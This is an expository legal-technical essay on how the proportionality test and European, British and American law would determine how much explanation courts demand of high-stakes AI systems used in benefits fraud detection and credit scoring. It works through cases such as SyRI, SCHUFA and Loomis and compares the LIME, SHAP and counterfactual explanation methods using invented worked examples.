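# How proportionality tests would set the interpretability demanded of high-stakes AI

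## The proportionality test and the kinds of evidence about how an AI system works

Proportionality is the test that courts in much of the world use to decide whether a government had good enough reason to limit a right. When someone objects that a measure infringes a right, such as a product ban or the matching of citizens' bank records, judges ask in a fixed order what the measure is for, whether it works, whether something milder would have worked as well, and whether the gain is worth the harm. Public authorities and companies now use AI systems to decide whom to investigate and whom to refuse credit. Many of these systems are opaque, and often even the people who built them can't tell how an input led to an output. Judges who apply the test to such a system need to know something about how it works. No known judgment uses the test to set a general standard for how much they need to know,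 so any such standard is an inference from how courts use the test elsewhere.

### The four steps

The test begins once a claimant has made a first case that a measure interferes with a protected right. The interference may be light, moderate or serious. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, set out four steps for what comes next:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure pursues a purpose that the constitution or treaty allows.
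2. Suitability: the measure contributes to that aim, at least to a minimum degree.
3. Necessity: no other measure would serve the aim equally well at less cost to the right.
4. Balancing, also known as proportionality in the strict sense: the gain justifies the harm to the right.

A measure that fails any one of these is disproportionate, and the judges need not go on to the next. (Some courts, including those of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights, normally leave out the first step as a separate stage.)

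A 1980 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court shows how the test works. The Chocolate Products Act of 1975 prohibited the sale of foods that shoppers might confuse with chocolate. According to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, an association that fought unfair competition invoked the Act against a company selling Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice. The ban had a legitimate aim, protecting shoppers from confusion, and it was suitable because it kept people from buying the sweets by mistake. But it failed the necessity requirement. As the legal theorist Alexy recounts in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the Court held that a duty to label the sweets would protect consumers just as effectively and restrict the seller less.

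The label may not work "just as effectively", since a hurried shopper may not read it. Nearly every necessity argument is open to this kind of objection. Pirker (2013), in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, notes that two measures arguably never achieve exactly the same result, so judges have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and that decision is partly a moral one. Pirker adds that the necessity step compares measures on only two values, the aim and the right. If the milder measure would also cost the state a lot more money, judges have to consider that third value at the balancing step.

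Suitability, by contrast, is easy to satisfy. Alexy says that laws rarely fail it. One exception he gives is a German law that made falconers pass a shooting exam, which failed because the Constitutional Court could not see how the exam would promote the proper practice of falconry. How easy the test is depends on who has to prove what. Judges can accept a plausible theory of why a measure should work, or insist on evidence that it does. For necessity, Pirker describes a division of labour that seems sensible for AI cases too. The complainant points to possible alternatives, and the side defending the measure, which usually holds the information, has to show what its measure and those alternatives would each achieve and restrict.

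### From Prussian police law to constitutional courts

The proportionality test grew out of German police law, which two centuries ago covered nearly everything the state did in the name of welfare and public safety. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the idea to jurists of the late eighteenth century, among them Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794. A clause in that code told the police to take "the necessary measures" to keep the peace. Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875, and by the 1880s its judges were relying on the word "necessary" to rule against the police. In 1886 they ruled that the police could not make a landowner remove a post from the edge of his property for safety reasons, because lighting it after dark would be enough.

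That is only the necessity step. Svarez had already described balancing, but as advice to a future king, and courts adopted it unevenly. In a 1953 dissertation, Rupprecht Krauss explained why necessity was not enough. If it were the only check, a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement, provided nothing milder would serve that interest. The Constitutional Court separated balancing from necessity in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law on pharmacies, and in 1965 it declared that proportionality had constitutional status.

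From there the test spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, New Zealand and Israel, as well as to the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization. By Stone Sweet and Mathews' count, virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted it by the end of the 1990s. The United States was a partial exception, because "strict scrutiny", its most demanding form of review, includes something very like the necessity step. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that rights lose their priority once judges weigh them like any other policy consideration. Alexy replies that a serious interference needs a correspondingly weighty reason, and he has also expressed this idea as a formula. Stone Sweet and Mathews think the test is the best option judges have, but concede that the necessity and balancing steps fully expose judges as lawmakers.

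### An authority, a model and 100,000 claims

Suppose a public authority pays benefits on 100,000 claims, each from a different person, and uses a model to choose which ones to investigate for fraud. The authority is the deployer because it uses the system on people. The company that built and sold the model is the provider. The model picks 5,000 claims. Of all 100,000 claims, 2,000 are wrongly paid because of fraud or an honest mistake. These figures are invented.

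If the authority picked 5,000 claims at random, it would expect to find about 100 of the wrongly paid ones, because 2% of all claims are wrongly paid. The model has to find more than that to be worth having. Even a model that caught all 2,000 wrongly paid claims would send investigators to 3,000 people whose payments were correct. These figures don't show how many of the 2,000 the real model catches, so somebody has to measure that.

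The Netherlands had a real system of this sort, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which linked personal data from several public bodies and flagged people as worth investigating for possible fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) lists some of the Dutch legislator's examples of warning signs: two people who live together but report different addresses, a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or a person with multiple garages who has owned multiple vehicles. The risk model that officials used stayed secret. We can assume that the invented authority's model uses inputs like these.

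### Two directions of review

A court can apply the test to the use of the model or to a demand that somebody explain the model, and the two reviews protect different people.

When judges review the system, they weigh the authority's use of an opaque model against the claimants' rights, typically their right to private life. The authority's aim is to stop wrong payments. The judges ask whether the model helps achieve that aim, whether a simpler model or another selection method would work as well with less intrusion, and whether the money and fairness gained justify the effects of the investigations on people, at least 3,000 of whom did nothing wrong. The District Court of The Hague reasoned similarly in the SyRI case. Both sides agreed that the legislation interfered with private life, and the court accepted the aim of fighting fraud. In February 2020 it nevertheless declared SyRI unlawful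 because the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy.

In a review of the explanation duty, the court tests the demand for explanation itself. A statute, regulator or court requires a company to disclose how its model works, and the company objects that this limits its rights or interests. Courts have long reviewed duties to inform in this way. In *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) examined whether compulsory health warnings on tobacco packs were compatible with basic rights, after tobacco companies had complained.

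Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply the same steps to a related demand, the EU's requirement that providers of the most advanced AI models test them for serious risks. A test is suitable if it yields enough information about the risk. It is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome, where burden includes both the resources it uses and the intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. It is balanced unless the burden clearly outweighs the benefit. The word "clearly" gives the regulator considerable room, and Mougan and colleagues note that EU courts allow regulators some discretion in technically complex assessments. They discuss tests of what a model can do, but their reasoning applies to demands for explanation with little change.

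The company treats the inputs and internal weights of its model as a trade secret. In a review of the system, this counts against the authority because the judges cannot check whether the model picks claims for reasons connected with wrong payment. Claimants also cannot contest a selection they do not understand, which arguably makes the interference more serious. In a review of the explanation duty, the secret counts against the duty because it is the interest that the company wants the court to protect. The judges will look for a milder duty that would preserve the secret, such as disclosure only to the court.

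European law already contains a version of that milder duty. An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit automatically. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the requirement: the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the firm believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The firm can then keep its secret from the customer without withholding evidence from the judge. In SyRI, by contrast, the state gave the judges no more information about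 the model than its published explanatory memorandum contained.

The two reviews are easy to confuse. A ruling that a company may keep its model confidential decides what the company must disclose, but leaves open whether an authority may keep using that model on 100,000 people. The authority could lose on that second question because the confidentiality leaves it without evidence to justify that use.

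### What each kind of evidence can answer

Evidence about how a system works can help prove claims made under the four steps, such as that the model selects on relevant grounds or that a more readable model would perform worse, though none of the steps is about explanation itself. Interpretability evidence means anything a deployer or provider produces to show how a system reaches its outputs. The main kinds help answer quite different questions, as the case of a flagged claimant in the benefits example illustrates.

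An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and follow directly. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a result; Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* uses one for credit scoring. Such a model shows the rule the system applies to everybody. If the authority used one, an official could trace the claimant's path through it, from two registered addresses to a sharp rise in the bank balance and then to a flag. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) cautions that interpretability depends on the reader. A simple formula that multiplies each input by a weight is interpretable to a reasonably skilled user, but the bare weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Guidance from the British data protection regulator, ICO's *Task 3 build*, lets developers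 choose between an interpretable model and a "black box" with supplementary tools to explain it.

Those supplementary tools produce post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain an opaque model's output afterwards. Their common weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that an explanation taken directly from an interpretable model is faithful by design, whereas a post-hoc one may distort the decision process. The EDPS (2023), the EU's data protection supervisor, headed a slide on post-hoc explanations "not a silver bullet".

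Feature attribution, the most familiar post-hoc method, assigns each input a share of the output to show which inputs counted most in a particular case. The two dominant techniques are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the claimant's file, scores each with the opaque model, and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model approximates the opaque one for files close to the claimant's. SHAP uses a method from game theory that treats the inputs as players who jointly produce the score, and credits each with its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. From either technique, the claimant might learn that the second address contributed most to her score and the bank balance somewhat less, but she would not learn whether a different address would have kept her off the list.

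For that she needs a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. An example is "If you had had one registered address and everything else had been the same, the model would not have flagged you." This kind of explanation is often the most useful for someone who wants to correct an error in her file. But many different changes may each have been enough to change the output, so whoever reports one decides which of them the claimant learns about.

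Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation produced a neural network's output by studying its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). They look for internal patterns that correspond to some concept, then suppress or amplify a pattern and check whether the output changes. In the benefits example, an analyst might look for an internal pattern that stands in for nationality in a model that never received nationality as an input, and test whether it affects who is investigated.

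Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Other kinds of models don't produce it, so it would become relevant if the authority had a language model read case files and recommend investigations. The text shows what reasons the model wrote down, but whether those reasons produced the recommendation is again a question of faithfulness.

Finally, behavioural testing measures a system's outputs and errors without looking inside it, including how often the system is right and for which groups it goes wrong. The authority could investigate the 5,000 flagged claims and also a random sample of the other 95,000, which it would need to estimate how many wrong payments the model misses. The tests that Mougan and colleagues discuss are of this type. Much of the evidence a deployer would offer on suitability is too, and it can be good evidence. *Validity, Reliability,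 and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benefit an institution has demonstrated independently can count in a system's favour even when the system's interpretation of a person remains in dispute. The authority could therefore show that its list contains far more than 100 wrong payments without being able to tell any one claimant why she is on it.

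## Which laws bring AI explanations before a court

A court can apply the proportionality test to an AI system only if someone has legal grounds to bring a case. People whom the state has investigated or turned down can often rely on a constitutional right. Many others need a more specific law that entitles them to information, and Europe now has several. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to individuals. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The "controller" in the table is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, usually the deployer.

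| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person concerned | The logic of an automated decision and its consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret the system's output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person concerned | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, on paper |
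| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Consumer | How the lender assessed creditworthiness | November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Controller | The person concerned | Information about the decision | February 2026 |

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Both rights depend on what counts as a decision, which is hard to say when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

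The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, dealt with this arrangement. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that only its customers made decisions.

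The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, and the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision in those circumstances. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not supply it because banks generally do not have it.

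It is less clear how far this reaches beyond credit. If the benefits authority's officials investigate all 5,000 claims the model picks, the model largely determines whom they investigate. But a claimant who keeps receiving her payments during the investigation may struggle to show that the flag affected her as much as the refusal of credit affected OQ. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues from national rulings that flagging people crosses the threshold if it changes their standing within a system and so their future access to it. That would probably cover a fraud flag that stays on file, though the CJEU did not go that far in SCHUFA.

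Article 22 prohibits a decision of this kind unless an exception applies. Scholars had disagreed about whether people had to object before the prohibition applied, and the CJEU held that they do not. The exceptions are that the person explicitly consents, that the decision is necessary for a contract, or that a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits authority would normally need such a law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions that the law may authorise monitoring for fraud and tax evasion.

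A law that authorises automated decisions must also meet the GDPR's general conditions. These include a proportionality test in Article 6(3), which requires a law on which a public authority bases its processing to be proportionate to a legitimate aim. According to the CJEU, the safeguards must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to keep errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. An authority can hardly show that it has these safeguards without evidence about its model, although behavioural testing might supply much of that evidence.

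The CJEU held in Dun & Bradstreet that the person must learn enough to challenge the decision. A Swedish case gives some idea of what falls short. In March 2022, as Mike recounts, Sweden's data protection authority fined the bank Klarna over the privacy notice for its automated credit decisions. The notice listed the types of data Klarna used, such as contact and financial information, but the authority held that the bank also had to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. National courts still disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions outside Article 22, which matters whenever an official or employee makes the final decision.

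### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act divides the work of explaining between providers and deployers. Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against the tendency to trust it automatically, and overriding it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to competent people and to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

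Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe whom the system will affect, what harm it might do and how people will oversee it. The assessment would be useful in court, but it may not address necessity, because the deployer does not have to compare the system with milder alternatives. Article 35 of the GDPR is better on this point because it requires controllers who plan high-risk processing to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

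Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The right can apply even when a human made the decision. According to the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected people themselves "consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

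A deployer might try to satisfy those words by describing where the model fits into its procedure, without explaining why the model gave this person a particular score. The European consumer organisation BEUC rejects that reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation has to enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR normally comes first.

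It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The new dates apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies (European Commission, *Article 86*), and the Omnibus changes neither its text nor its date, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

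Article 86 probably has almost no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already public. But under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, December 2027, only if the design changes significantly after it. Every system now in use was on the market before that date, and the wording is not limited to Chapter III, so it seems to exempt their operators from Article 86 too.

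If this reading is right, a bank could keep using an unchanged scoring system indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This is odd, because the European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and a deployer needs neither to tell people why it refused them. A court could therefore look for a narrower reading of Article 111(2), but the text does not easily support one.

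### Borrowers in the EU and claimants in Britain

Borrowers have had a better option since 20 November 2026, when the rules of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), began to apply. Article 18(8) covers every creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. Consumers can demand a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. If the lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

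The lender owes this explanation even if it bought the score from another company. The CJEU had closed the gap in OQ's case by making the scoring company responsible, and the directive now gives banks a reason to find out how the scores they buy are produced. The directive does not cover mortgages, most loans above €100,000 or agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026. Because it is a directive, consumers must rely on the national law that implements it and cannot enforce it directly against a private bank.

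Britain, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Companies and authorities may now generally make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires the controller to inform people about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The phrase "information about decisions" is vaguer than "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ministers may add to the safeguards by regulation.

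Article 22C also does not apply where there is "meaningful human involvement", so it misses the common case in which a model recommends and an official decides. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of English public law already covers that case. The rule requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right question. Lord Diplock stated it in a 1970s case about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep the schools, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with replacing them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them.

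Huq would apply this to AI by having officials who rely on a recommendation inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the individual case. The more they rely on the system, the more extensive the inquiry should be. The benefits authority would find it hard to defend 5,000 investigations if nobody there had ever asked how often the model was right.

The Tameside duty is still much weaker than proportionality. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and they do not ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because information about a system's reliability can become so central that a decision made without it is irrational. Test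 results might satisfy that standard without explaining how the model works inside. A claimant in England who wants stricter review needs a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, which brings in proportionality through the Human Rights Act 1998.

### How the test reaches private companies

In most countries, constitutional rights directly bind only the state, so a bank that refuses a loan does not have to justify the refusal as a ministry would. The bank also has rights of its own, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

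Data protection law is the most direct way around this, because the GDPR binds both companies and authorities. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f) may process personal data only if the processing is necessary for those interests and the person's rights do not override them. These conditions resemble the necessity and balancing steps of a proportionality test. The CJEU noted in SCHUFA that national legislatures cannot fix the result of that balancing in advance. Similar reasoning applies when a company says an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. If an employee could have made the decision just as well, the company will struggle to show that automating it was necessary.

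Legislatures also apply the test themselves when they impose duties on companies. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, for example, defends a new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. It accepts that the ban limits free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argues that it is proportionate because it is "closely tailored". A company that objected to a duty to provide explanations would want a court to check the same kind of reasoning.

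Private law can also bring AI explanations before a court, because German civil courts have to interpret the general clauses of contract and property law in the light of constitutional rights. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nationwide stadium ban that a club had imposed on a football fan, but held that an organiser with so much power to exclude people needs an objective reason for doing so, must normally hear them first and must give its reasons on request. A scoring company that can shut people out of credit has comparable power, though a court would have to extend the ruling to cover it.

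The European Court of Human Rights reached a private employer in a similar way in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), after the employer had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him. The Court faulted the Romanian judges for failing, among other things, to consider whether the company could have used less intrusive means. The case was formally against Romania, but the Court expected the national judges to test the company's conduct.

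### Burden of proof and intensity of review

OQ's case shows why the burden of proof matters. The data protection authority in Hesse had rejected her complaint because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking the German rules on scoring. She could hardly have established it herself while SCHUFA kept the factors and weights secret. The CJEU pointed out that Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, which include lawfulness, transparency and accuracy. German law also required the data behind a score to be "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction. A controller that cannot produce evidence on these points should therefore lose on them.

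Claimants still have to show that the law covers their case, which can also be difficult. OQ benefited from a finding that banks follow the score in almost all cases, which an ordinary applicant could not prove. Claimants carry more of the burden under the Tameside duty, because they have to persuade the court that the authority's inquiries were so limited that they were irrational.

Judges also vary how closely they examine the evidence. In EU law, a serious interference leads to stricter review. When the CJEU struck down the EU's data retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it held that the legislature had little discretion because storing records of nearly everyone's calls and internet use interfered so seriously with private life. Judges usually review technically complex questions less strictly, and often accept an expert body's assessment unless it is manifestly wrong.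 A fraud model that searches the data of 100,000 people gives judges reasons for both strict review and deference.

But an authority must still produce evidence when courts defer to it on technical questions. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the CJEU held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion, even when the assessment is complex. In 1991, the Court had declared invalid the European Commission's refusal to let the Technical University of Munich import an electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had acted on the advice of a group of experts who lacked the scientific knowledge the question required. The Court reasoned that an institution's duties to examine the facts carefully and give adequate reasons matter even more when it has wide discretion. Huq notes that English judges have said something similar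 about the Tameside duty.

This is awkward for an authority that bought its model from a provider and can't explain how it works. Judges defer to a body's technical assessments because it knows more than they do, but this authority may know no more than the court about the model's inner workings. Judges also don't have to accept a data protection regulator's view that a system is lawful. The CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that a regulator's decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review.

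### Due process in the United States

American courts have no general proportionality test. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a government algorithm will usually rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Supreme Court set out the main standard in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. Judges consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help. They weigh these against the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later.

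The standard resembles balancing, but it is about procedure. Judges can use it to order an agency to explain a score if the explanation would help people catch errors, but it gives them much less reason to ask whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not check whether his score was accurate because the company that made the tool kept its weights secret. The court noted that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it required written warnings about the tool's limits and told judges not to use the score to decide whether somebody goes to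 prison or for how long. Checking the inputs is a poor substitute for checking the model, because accurate inputs can still produce a bad prediction.

Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district rated them with software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those who scored low. The software company treated its method as a trade secret, and the district could not recalculate the scores itself. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The court did not think they were entitled to the company's secrets, but if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores this way. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

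The outcomes probably differed in large part because the score mattered more in Houston, where it could end a career largely by itself, than in Wisconsin, where it was one consideration among several. In SCHUFA, the CJEU similarly asked whether the score played a determining role. Due process, like other constitutional rights, does not normally bind private companies, so an American who is denied a bank loan relies on statutes such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles her to specific reasons. Neither the Wisconsin nor the Houston court had to decide whether a simpler model that people could read would have predicted just as well, which a court applying the necessity step would have to consider.

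## Whether an explanation achieves its purpose (suitability)

A suitable measure contributes to its aim, so whether an explanation is suitable depends on what it is for. People who demand explanations of high-stakes AI systems have at least four aims:

- to let a person contest a decision about her
- to let the official or employee who operates the system catch its errors
- to detect discrimination
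- to let a court review the system as a whole

An explanation can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. A list of the inputs that most affected a decision might help a claimant notice an outdated address in her file, but a judge could not learn from it how often the model is wrong.

Judges may face this question when they review either the system or the duty to explain it. In the first case, the benefits authority might offer explanations as a safeguard that makes its model acceptable, and it loses that safeguard if the explanations don't work. In the second, a company might argue that the duty is unsuitable because explanations help nobody. That argument will probably fail, because laws such as the Consumer Credit Directive leave the method open, and the duty is suitable if any permitted method helps consumers to some degree. Evidence against a particular method is therefore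 a bigger problem for a deployer that relies on it than for the legislature.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods work

LIME creates altered copies of a person's file, fits a linear formula to the model's scores for them, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Copies closer to the real file get more weight in the fit, and someone has to choose how many copies to create and how quickly the weight falls as copies differ more from the file. Because the alterations are random, two runs can produce different coefficients for the same decision.

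SHAP starts from a comparison. It takes the score of a reference applicant, or the average score of a group of them, and divides the gap between that score and the real applicant's score among the inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the share of input *j*, which comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games in the 1950s:

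$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model is given only the applicant's values for the inputs in *S*. The bracket is the change in score when *j* is added to *S*, and the fraction weights these changes so that they sum to the average over all orders of adding the inputs. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from reference applicants, whom somebody has to choose.

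Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, monthly income in thousands of euros and years in the current job. The score is 10 × income + 2 × income × years, and the lender approves loans from 42 points upwards. A 25-year-old woman who earns €2,000 and has been in her job for one year scores 24, so the lender refuses her. (The model is invented, and simple enough that anyone can check the explanations.)

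One reasonable baseline is a typical applicant under 30, who earns €3,000, has two years in the job and scores 42. If SHAP swaps in the woman's income first, the score falls by 14, and swapping in her job history then lowers it by another 4. In the opposite order, her job history lowers the score by 6 and her income by 12. Averaged over the two orders, income lowers her score by 13 points and job history by 5. With another reasonable baseline, a typical applicant of any age who also earns €3,000 but has eight years in the job, the same calculation gives a very different result.

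| Baseline | Baseline's score | Points lost to income | Points lost to job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant under 30 | 42 | 13 | 5 |
| Typical applicant of any age | 78 | 19 | 35 |

The lender can truthfully give either income or job history as the main reason for the refusal, depending on which applicants it compares her with. That choice could matter a great deal in court, because young people have had less time to build up a job history, and comparing her only with other young people hides most of that effect. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference applicants, but the lender still has to choose which ones.

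For the same applicant, a counterfactual method could report many different changes. The lender would have approved the loan if she had earned €3,500, if she had spent five and a half years in her job, or if she had earned €3,000 and spent two years there. Each statement is true, and anyone with access to the model can verify it. Counterfactuals also show whether a given change would have been enough for approval, which the SHAP figures do not. Compared with other young applicants, her main problem was income, but if she had earned the typical €3,000 with nothing else changed, she would have scored 36 and the lender would still have refused her.

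### When the deployer chooses the explanation

These choices are fairly harmless if whoever makes them wants the explanation to be useful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposed interests. A lender that expects a rejected applicant to sue has no incentive to give her the explanation that would help her most. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and even the model, and it can usually defend each choice as reasonable.

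Bordt and colleagues show how much room there is to choose between explanations. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about the same person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 inputs, while the counterfactual tool DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Two types of model they trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, but the SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient about whom the models agreed. Perhaps most worrying, on a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

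Their charts mostly show individual cases, so they are better evidence that methods can disagree widely than of how often they do. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods more systematically on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they asked about handling such disagreements relied on ad hoc rules, such as preferring a method they already knew.

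Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should largely ignore the deployer's explanations. She can check whether an explanation matches the model only if she can query the model, and then she can test it directly for whatever worries her, using data she chooses. Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers still don't know exactly which legal questions such queries can settle.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), a more recent attempt to match methods to legal duties, rates SHAP more favourably. It scores ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. An explanation has "no false positives" if it names only inputs that influenced the output, and "no false negatives" if it names every input that did. A stable method gives similar explanations for similar files. Anchors, another method in the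 comparison, looks for short if-then rules under which the model almost always gives the same output in similar cases.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

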